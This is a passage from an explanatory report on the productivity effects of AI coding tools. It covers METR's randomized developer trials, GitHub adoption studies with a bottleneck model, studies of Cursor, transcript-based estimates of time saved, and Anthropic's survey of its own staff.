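The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. The trial ran from February to June 2025, but developers did most of the tasks in February and March. METR gave the developers Cursor subscriptions and basic training in Cursor's agent. In the recordings METR examined closely, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet.

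Developers never prompted a model in about one in six of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which an employer would also want to know before buying AI tools.

### How a 34% gap became 19%

The trial measured the change in completion time, defined here as the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. A positive figure means developers were slower with AI.

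Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but this raw figure overstates the slowdown because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in that group. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of this size is quite likely to arise by chance (p = 0.28).

Becker and colleagues corrected for it with the developers' own forecasts. This is safe because developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced them. The correction is a regression:

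log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is the variation that the forecast doesn't explain. β is the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. It was about 0.174, which means tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed (e^0.174 − 1 ≈ 0.19).

A rough check gives a similar answer. The tasks with AI allowed were about 9% harder according to the forecasts, and 1.34 divided by 1.09 is about 1.23. Most of the remaining difference between 23% and 19% probably comes from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks.

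The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slowdown too small to notice to one that would take more than a day out of a developer's working week.

### What people expected and what they believed afterwards

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The experts received details of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and were offered money for accurate predictions. The table shows all the answers as minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

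| Source of the figure | Change in completion time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The developers believed they had saved 20 minutes on such a task, when on average they had lost 19. After weeks of using the tools, they had changed their estimate by only four minutes.

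The developers' forecasts tracked how long tasks actually took fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but they had some sense of where it would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where the developers expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

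This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. A task can also feel faster because it is less tiring or more fun. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom and did 19 tasks for the trial, wrote afterwards that getting the agent to do repetitive work was like an interactive game, and more enjoyable than typing out nearly identical code. But Denicola did not think it was quicker, and clearly saw the time lost to the agent's missteps only after rereading the notes from each task.

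One other participant said that work with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have done so because they still thought it saved time, but a tool that makes work easier can be worth using even if the work takes longer.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2022 Copilot trial at the start of the previous section, the freelancers guessed a gain well below the one that Peng and colleagues measured. The error can go in either direction, so nobody can correct a self-reported gain by subtracting 39 points from it.

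### Where the time went

METR had people label 128 of the screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. These covered 143 hours, or 29% of the time developers spent on the tasks. METR then removed recordings with technical faults, forbidden use of AI or a large mismatch with the reported time, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took about 4%, or roughly 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task.

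The waiting may have lost developers more than 4% of their time if it broke their concentration. One developer reported spending the pauses on Twitter, but another said they never lasted more than about 20 seconds. The labelled recordings may also not be typical, because METR labelled shorter ones first and developers often did not record small changes after a review.

Several of the tasks Denicola describes involved writing many tests for jsdom, which has an established test format. The agent had many examples in neighbouring folders, but it still left out the link to the relevant bug report, repeated titles and tested things that no user had reported. Denicola kept improving the prompt until the agent could write three or four acceptable tests in a row. Then it would go wrong, often in bizarre ways, and Denicola had to start a new session with the same prompt. One batch of tests took 4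 hours 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour.

Forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with or without AI, so a single overrun proves little. Without AI, Denicola took 6 minutes on a bug fix forecast to take 20, and 90 minutes on an infrastructure task forecast to take 60.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible contributors to the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. Much of the evidence comes from interviews or from comparisons between small groups of tasks, so they present it as suggestive.

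The first likely cause of the slowdown is developers' optimism about AI. Using AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped, which should have eliminated the slowdown. But developers who believed that it was saving them a fifth of their time had no reason to stop.

Familiarity with the project also seems to have mattered. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers knew well and on tasks they needed little documentation for, although METR collected ratings of familiarity and documentation needs only for the second half of the tasks. One participant had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone uses Git, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of a project, said there was "no way agent mode can do better than me".

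A third cause was probably the size and complexity of the code. Developers described having to find and undo changes that agents had made to unrelated parts of a file or the project. One said that during a large restructuring, AI had "introduced as many errors as it fixed".

The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated, and they had usually already spent time reading and testing the suggestions they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, all reported having to modify it, and 56% often had to make major changes.

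Finally, the developers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One explained that a line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. That information wasn't available to the model and would have been hard to explain in a prompt. METR's separate test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two of these projects is consistent with this explanation, since the agent's code could pass the tests and still fall short of the project's standards.

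These causes overlap. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor, and an expert in a mature project loses little by working without a newcomer's help and has more to correct in a newcomer's work. A beginner in a small new project would be in nearly the opposite position.

### Are 16 developers enough?

The trial had only 16 developers, but each did some tasks with AI and some without. A developer's general speed therefore affected both averages, and the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of tasks, which was 246.

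The small number of developers mainly limits how far the result applies to other people. Twelve of the 16 appeared to be slower with AI and four faster, though the estimate for any one person is very uncertain. Becker and colleagues also calculated the confidence interval with methods that allow for similarities between one developer's tasks. Most gave about the same interval, but one that simulates drawing a new set of developers gave a somewhat wider one. Because the lower limit was a slowdown of only 2%, a slightly wider interval could include no effect.

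A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated what similar trials might find. Results usually differ between trials because the participants, tasks and conditions differ. A single trial cannot show by how much, so the reanalysis used typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials. Under those assumptions and a vaguer one, the probability that AI slowed developers on average across such trials was between 66% and 79%. Under one of the assumptions drawn from economic trials, the average effect could have been anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

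That wide range comes mostly from the reanalysis's assumptions about other trials. Its estimate for METR's developers and tasks barely changed and still pointed to a slowdown. The trial is therefore much better evidence that AI slowed these developers than that it slowed developers in general.

### Little experience with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Many critics thought their inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools take much longer to master than people expect, so developers slow down while learning. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, was harsher and thought METR had ignored a "long steep learning curve" (quoted on the blog thezvi).

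The slowdown did not clearly shrink during the trial, as it should have if a few weeks of practice were enough to solve the problem. Leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did made little difference, and developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not. The change of editor did not seem to be the cause either, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when they used AI.

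Critics could point to the only developer reported to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Willison quoted the passage about this. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This developer was slower with AI. With both included, the estimated effect of AI on experienced users' speed is roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle whether long practice helps, and the original figure should no longer count as evidence that it does.

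Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found gains among people with no more experience with their tools than the trial's developers had. He added that before the results came in, most outside reviewers who asked about experience had worried only about prompting experience, which nearly all the developers had. Long use of AI might also make people worse at working without it, which would increase the measured benefit even if they were no faster with AI than before.

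Denicola also doubted that inexperience was a major cause, finding agent mode easy to learn after METR's training and some reading. A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT* pointed out that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end, and that METR's staff, who had watched the recordings, thought the developers used it reasonably.

This evidence makes a short learning period an unlikely explanation but, as Rush accepted, does not rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to acquire. Denicola, for example, had written no standing instructions on jsdom's conventions for the agent, because the effort seemed too great for nine tasks. Someone who used an agent on the same project every day would have had more reason to write them.

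### Self-reported times and extra work

The main result depends on times that the developers reported themselves, and they knew which tasks allowed AI. For tasks with usable recordings, the estimated slowdown from AI was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on reported times, so misreporting is unlikely to have produced the result.

Reviewers had not finished with 27 tasks by the end of the trial, so Becker and colleagues filled in the time for later changes with the average for the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tested two extremes, adding an hour to each unreviewed task in one condition and nothing in the other, then the reverse. These gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Developers also left 13 tasks unfinished, but those who finished all their tasks were 21% slower with AI, much like the rest.

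Developers also rarely used AI when it was not allowed. METR saw them do so on 3 of 54 recorded no-AI tasks, at least once apparently by accident. It had already excluded one developer who did so often.

It is harder to tell whether developers did more work when they had AI, and Becker and colleagues leave the question open. A task such as "improve the error messages" leaves room for doing more or less, and some participants said AI had encouraged them to take on tedious extras. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when AI was allowed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and AI-written code is often longer without doing more. Developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

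Paying developers by the hour gave them no reason to hurry on tasks with or without AI, so it would have biased the comparison only if they dawdled more when they had AI. A bonus for each finished task could have encouraged them to split up their work or lower their standards.

### Unusual people and projects

Becker and colleagues agree with critics that the setting was unusual. Few programmers have spent five years on the same million lines of code, and few employers review changes as strictly as these projects did. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence that AI slows most developers, and they think people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code may well have saved a lot of time.

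The tasks covered only part of these developers' usual work. Most were at the smaller end of their usual range because METR had asked for tasks of up to two hours. Small, well-defined tasks suit AI, but they also suit an expert who already knows which file to open. The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

How developers use agents matters too. Participants generally had one agent helping with one task. Denicola thought the best hope of a real gain was to write detailed instructions for many tasks and let agents work on them in parallel. If one agent spent half an hour searching folders, the developer could review another's work instead of waiting. Cloud agents that made this convenient arrived only in May 2025, after Denicola and most of the other participants had finished.

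Recruitment may also have introduced bias, because developers who depended on AI would have had good reason to avoid a trial that took it away for half of their tasks. METR heard no such concern while recruiting, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for this reason. Within a year, this reluctance had become a serious problem.

### The follow-up of late 2025

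METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again assigned each task at random but now paid developers $50 an hour.

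Negative numbers mean that developers were faster with AI:

| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | Minutes with AI for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 |

People often misread these figures, partly because of the wording. METR's post describes 18% less time as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses negative numbers for slowdowns instead, and gives the first trial's interval as roughly −40% to −2%. Some posts treated the −18% as a firm finding, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to their claim that METR had shown an 18% productivity boost. Even if the estimate were exact, 18% less time would mean about 22% more tasks per hour.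 Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence of a gain by itself.

The change among returning developers looks more convincing. If the two estimates were independent, the move from +19% to −18% would be about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance usually produces. But only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have differed from the six who did not. Their pay and their choice of tasks had also changed.

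### Why METR did not trust the new data

The main problem was a selection effect. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing the people who expected the most from it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main reason developers became more selective, though lower pay probably contributed.

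A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI, seven of them take 95 minutes and three take 40. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will find a change of −5%. The change across all ten is

(7 × 95 + 3 × 40) / (10 × 100) − 1 = −21.5%

This is why METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved. The argument depends only on developers being able to rank tasks by how much AI would help. They could do this in the first trial, even though they overestimated the help on all of the tasks. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, though its size is unknown.

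METR considered the other problems less serious, and they could bias the results in either direction. Some developers left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI on them, and one finished none of his or her no-AI tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI would look too short and AI would seem less useful than it was. But some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in the amount of testing or documentation. If they took less care with AI, part of the time saved was not a real gain.

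Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer could start an agent on one task and do something else until it finished. Counting the whole wait toward the first task would make AI look slow, while leaving it out would ignore the effort of switching between tasks and checking on the agent. Developers told METR they had trouble reporting these times.

Another difficulty is that AI can change which tasks people choose to do. Some participants said they now took on different work, favouring tasks that agents were good at. A project may then gain from features that nobody would have written by hand, and a trial that times the old kind of task will not measure this benefit. Time savings can also overstate the benefit, since saving a lot of time on a new task is worth little if the task was not worth doing. In May 2026 METR proposed distinguishing between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new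 tasks and uplift in the value of the work, which can differ substantially.

Based partly on conversations with participants, METR concluded that developers probably saved more time with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Trials without a group that works by hand

None of the replacement designs METR considered solves every problem. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more of the people who rely on AI and need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but would lose the realism that made the first trial unusual.

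METR has since tried a version of the fixed task in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design can track how much more useful each new model is than the last, but it cannot measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

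## Records of real work on GitHub and in agent transcripts

By late 2025 many developers would no longer join trials that made them work without AI, but researchers can still study the records that ordinary work leaves. GitHub keeps the date and author of every public commit, and a coding agent can save a transcript of each session. These records cover far more people than any trial, but developers chose whether and when to use AI, so those who used it may differ from those who didn't.

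In the largest of these studies, developers roughly doubled their commits after adopting coding agents, while releases rose by about a fifth. The agents probably caused most of the rise in commits. It is much less certain that they caused the rise in releases, because releases rose more than half as much among developers who adopted a tool without AI.

### Growth without a comparison group

Two open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, show why counting merged pull requests is not enough to measure AI's effect. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) report in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* that vLLM merged an average of 38 pull requests a month from February to September 2023 and 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, but vLLM gained about ten active contributors a month, and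 demand for software that runs language models was growing fast. Li and colleagues had no comparison group and do not claim that AI caused the growth.

They conclude that people drove it, because bot accounts opened fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. But developers often submit an agent's work under their own names, so the low bot share doesn't establish that.

### Matching adopters with developers from a year earlier

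In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues built a comparison group for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public activity with Microsoft's private records of Copilot use, and dated each developer's adoption in one of these ways:

- For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered nothing else.
- For agents that work beside the developer, they used the first recorded use of Copilot's agent mode, or the first commit to a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which holds instructions for Claude Code.
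- For agents that work alone, they used the first pull request from Copilot's cloud agent or from Codex.

They then matched each adopter with a developer who had never visibly adopted any of the tools. The match had to have opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier (or in the same week, for tools whose adoption was dated from Microsoft's records). From these candidates, they picked the one whose commits over the previous 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's.

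Suppose someone first used Codex on 10 September 2025, and their commits rose from 4 a week to 9, an increase of 125%. Their match opened a pull request on 10 September 2024 and went from 4 commits a week to 5, an increase of 25%. The estimated effect for this pair is the difference, 100 percentage points.

The pull request matters because people often try a new tool when they are busy, so comparing them with someone who was idle that day would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues took the matches from a year earlier because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI in ways that left no public trace.

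Developers who adopted an autonomous agent also used other agents more, so the study separated their effects. It attributed commits in the autonomous agent's own pull requests to that agent, and any change in the developer's other commits to agents that work alongside the developer.

### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is for Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Demirer and colleagues included it as a check on their method.

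| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 23% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 12% |

The study's headline results come from adding the figures for commits from left to right. The cumulative gains are about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when developers also use agents that work beside them, and 180% with all three. Few developers, if any, contributed to every figure, because the autocomplete figure comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

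The abstract contrasts the 180% gain in commits with a 30% rise in releases. But the 30% excludes agents working alone, which could not publish releases themselves. For the two kinds of tool it does cover, commits rose by about 145%, so the gain in releases is still much smaller.

The 20% rise in releases was also very uneven across products. Adopters of Claude Code had 29% more releases, while the estimates for Codex and Copilot's agent mode were close to zero. The products attracted different people, so this is weak evidence that Claude Code was the better tool.

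### Why review can become a bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall as a weak-link problem. Software passes through several stages, and people still have to do some of the work at each one. If AI speeds up only the writing of code, unfinished work piles up at the next stage. Engineers' accounts fit this explanation. In a survey reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% said they spent less time writing code, and the balance of their work shifted towards checking it.

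The study describes each stage with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here y is the output of a stage, such as finished pull requests, x is the input from the previous stage, such as code, and e is the effort put into the stage itself, such as human review. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the stage depends on x. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is large, extra code can make up for a shortage of review. As σ approaches zero, output depends entirely on whichever input is scarcer.

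A σ of about 0.25 (ρ = −3) and a weight of about 0.75 fit the autocomplete data best. The table below applies these values to a team that starts with one unit of code and one of review. The last column uses the same weight but sets σ to 1.

| Code | Review | Output if σ = 0.25 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.59 | 5.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
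| 10 | 2 | 3.15 | 6.69 |

With σ at 0.25, doubling the code raises output by 43%, but increasing the code from two units to ten adds little more. At ten units, the code is raised to the power −3, which gives 0.001 and leaves little in the formula besides the review term, 0.25. Output can therefore never exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, no matter how much code is added.

Review becomes much more valuable at the same time. Doubling it raises output by only 9% at the start, but by almost 100% once the team has ten units of code.

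Demirer and colleagues apply their formula to the whole chain by feeding the result of each stage into the next. Starting from the 228% increase in lines of code from autocomplete, the formula gives increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These are close to the measured increases. For agents that work alongside the developer, the same calculation gives 32% more commits, far below the measured 109%. The researchers attribute the gap to agents also helping directly with later stages, where there are fewer bottlenecks left to pass through.

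The value of 0.25 is rough because it comes from fitting two numbers to five results and assumes that every stage works alike and that people do not move their time from writing to reviewing. It also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files. If AI-written code is wordier, part of that drop has nothing to do with review. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion themselves, but people can accept wordy code too. Docker's column also falls steeply from lines to releases, so such a pattern can arise without AI. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive.

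### More apps, but no more use

The estimate for releases leaves out anyone whose projects had no release in the weeks before adoption, because the study measures each change against the developer's earlier average. It would therefore miss cases where AI helped someone publish a first program. The exclusion removed most developers, leaving only about 7,300 of the roughly 57,000 adopters of Copilot's cloud agent who were in the analysis of commits.

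Some of those first programs appear in app stores, which did start adding apps faster. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. In Google's store, new apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, though that growth began in 2024, before most agents existed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

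Demirer and colleagues then totaled the use of each month's new apps in their first three months. They counted downloads for Google and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. A larger share of new apps had almost no users. The share with fewer than 10 ratings in Apple's store rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

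The new apps may have been worse, or just as good but harder to find among so many others. The data don't show which explanation is right. Three months is also a short time to find an audience, and an app written for one club or small firm can be useful without ever getting ten ratings. The stores do not record which apps AI helped to write, so the link between agents and the extra apps is inferred from their timing.

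None of this covers software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

### Were the adopters simply busier?

Before adoption, the adopters' activity followed the same trend as their matches' on every measure, so they were probably not already speeding up. This comparison cannot rule out another change in the same week as adoption, such as a new job or a large new project that prompted someone to try Claude Code.

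Docker is a useful comparison for this problem because the study dated its adoption much as it dated Claude Code's, by the first commit to a particular file. Commits jumped by 413% in the week after people adopted Docker, then settled at 23% above the comparison group. People who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, had a similar burst, and their later increase of 14% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A burst around adoption is therefore normal for any tool, so the later weeks are a better measure of its effect.

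Docker may really make people more productive, so its 23% is better treated as an upper limit on this bias than as an estimate. Subtracting all of it from the gain with agents that work alongside the developer still leaves 86% more commits. The same subtraction for releases leaves 8%, with a margin of error that includes zero if the two estimates are independent.

Autocomplete does worse on this check. Docker's estimates are larger than autocomplete's for files, pull requests and releases, although Demirer and colleagues describe the effects of the tools without AI as much smaller at every stage. They also present the 36% rise in commits as consistent with the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found in randomized trials, but those trials counted pull requests, for which the matched estimate is 11%. That is still within the trials' wide margin of error, but the agreement is much less striking.

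The timing of the gains is better evidence that agents had a real effect. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits shrank and levelled off, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Starting a new job in the spring would not produce that pattern. People who started using autocomplete when it was new, in mid-2022, showed no later rise, and its underlying model did not change during the period studied.

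The percentages are less informative about the most productive developers. Each person counts equally in the average, so large percentage gains from a low base raise it a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. In the study, agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter, who had averaged less than one a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter. A separate estimate for the most active tenth was a 12% gain in commits. Among the tenth with the most releases, the estimated change in releases was slightly negative.

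The results also depend on which developers the data include. Someone who tried Claude Code for an afternoon without writing a `CLAUDE.md` file does not count as an adopter. Developers who stopped committing altogether drop out of the averages instead of counting as zeros, although the same rule applies to the developers they are matched with. For agents that work alone, the public data included only 24% of users in November 2025, because the rest used them only on private projects. Instead of relying on such traces, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier for *Who is using AI to code?* to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits. This method can detect people who never disclose that they use AI, but its results depend on the classifier's accuracy.

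Counts also don't distinguish good commits from bad ones. The study found that commits did not get smaller after adoption, which is evidence that people were not splitting their work to raise the count. But it did not directly measure quality or include the time other people spent reviewing the extra pull requests. Anthropic's counts of its own merged code have the same limits.

### Companies and projects that took up Cursor

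Two studies of Cursor, the AI code editor, look at whole organisations and projects, where extra work for reviewers is easier to see. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's own website, reports that organisations already using Cursor then merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend in organisations that did not use it. The rate at which they reverted merged changes and the size of a typical pull request did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

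The study drew on tens of thousands of users, but the trade publication LeadDev reports that the 39% comes from comparing 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that did not. With so few in the comparison group, one or two unusual companies could change the result substantially. Companies that chose Cursor early may also have been growing faster or been more eager to change how they worked.

Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often than juniors did, while juniors accepted more autocomplete suggestions. Schulz suggests that experienced people may write better instructions, choose better-defined tasks or be more confident in their ability to judge the result.

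The other study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. Development was much faster at first, but the gain did not last. Code complexity and the number of warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely faults without running it, both rose substantially and stayed high.

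He and colleagues then used a second statistical model to test whether these changes were connected. The results indicated that the added warnings and complexity were major causes of the later slowdown. Unlike a queue of unreviewed pull requests, this bottleneck arises after the project accepts the code, which then makes later changes harder.

It is unclear why the gain that He and colleagues found faded while the one in the GitHub data lasted at least 30 weeks. He and colleagues studied early adopters of one editor, while the strongest late gains in the GitHub data came from Claude Code after a much better model arrived. A developer can also stay busy while one project slows down, for instance by committing to several projects. Earlier AI use may also matter. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* found large early gains from agents only in projects where an agent was the first AI tool to leave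 visible traces. If that holds widely, the 180% figure, which adds the gains from autocomplete and agents together, overstates what a team that already used AI got from agents.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

GitHub shows what people produced but not how long it took. In February 2026 METR published an attempt to measure time directly, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in January. For each person and day, it calculated

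time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The analysis calculated time spent with AI from the messages people typed. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window once if it had at least one message, no matter how many agents the person was running.

GPT-4o condensed the long transcripts, and GPT-5 judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to do them without AI. Failed requests, setting up agents and fixing the agent's own trivial bugs counted as zero minutes. If someone typed in nine ten-minute windows and GPT-5 estimated six hours for the finished work, the factor would be 360 minutes divided by 90, or 4.

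The seven people's time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR notes that developers in its randomized trial worked on one issue at a time, which may have hidden gains from running agents in parallel. But it is hard to tell from seven people whether parallel agents explain the highest factor or whether that person also had more suitable work.

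METR could check GPT-5's time estimates against only 34 human estimates. The two were usually within a factor of two or three of each other, and GPT-5's were longer in most cases. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold time saving from none, but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

METR believes that even an exact factor would overstate how much more useful work people did. The staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. If someone spends four hours with Claude Code at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, they finish in eight hours what would otherwise have taken 20, an overall factor of 2.5. The staff were also specialists, who would have done the same tasks without Claude Code faster than the engineer GPT-5 was told to imagine.

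Some of the tasks were not worth much either. One staff member went through eight pull requests and found that about three and a half were work nobody would have done without AI. Those made up nearly half of the estimated time. METR also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made their work over a few days, and every answer was below the calculated speedup.

METR therefore treats each person's factor as a soft upper bound on their real gain. The gain could exceed it if AI helped that person even more on work outside Claude Code, though METR thinks that unlikely for these seven people. The ten-minute windows also add some uncertainty. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing counts as no time, which inflates the factor, while a single short message counts as ten minutes, which lowers it.

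## Surveys of engineers and researchers

Surveys can show why developers give some tasks to AI and keep others, and whether they trust the results. Commit records and transcripts show little about either. In 2025 most developers used AI, but many distrusted its accuracy, and they tended to do design work and work on live systems themselves. Many also reported productivity gains, but the size of those gains is uncertain because respondents had to imagine how the same work would have gone without AI.

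### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2025, when its strongest models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier by their own estimates (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). One in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

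The most common daily use was debugging (55% of staff), followed by getting explanations of existing code (42%) and adding new features (37%). But more than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, the lowest available answer, which includes anyone who could delegate nothing. Staff may have differed on whether "fully delegate" allowed for a quick look at the result.

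Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, including small tools, interactive charts, documentation and exploratory experiments. Suppose the percentages apply directly to output, so that a 50% gain means an engineer who used to produce 100 units of work now produces 150. Claude is involved in 59% of the 150 units, and 27% of that part is new, which comes to about 24 units. The other 126 units are work that someone would have done anyway, a gain of 26%. If the staff's estimates are right, the benefit to the company was somewhere between 26% and 50%, depending on how much the new work was worth.

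### What staff delegated and what they kept

Staff mostly gave Claude work that was self-contained or easy to check, or where poor code would do little harm, such as a throwaway research script. They also gave it work they found dull. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

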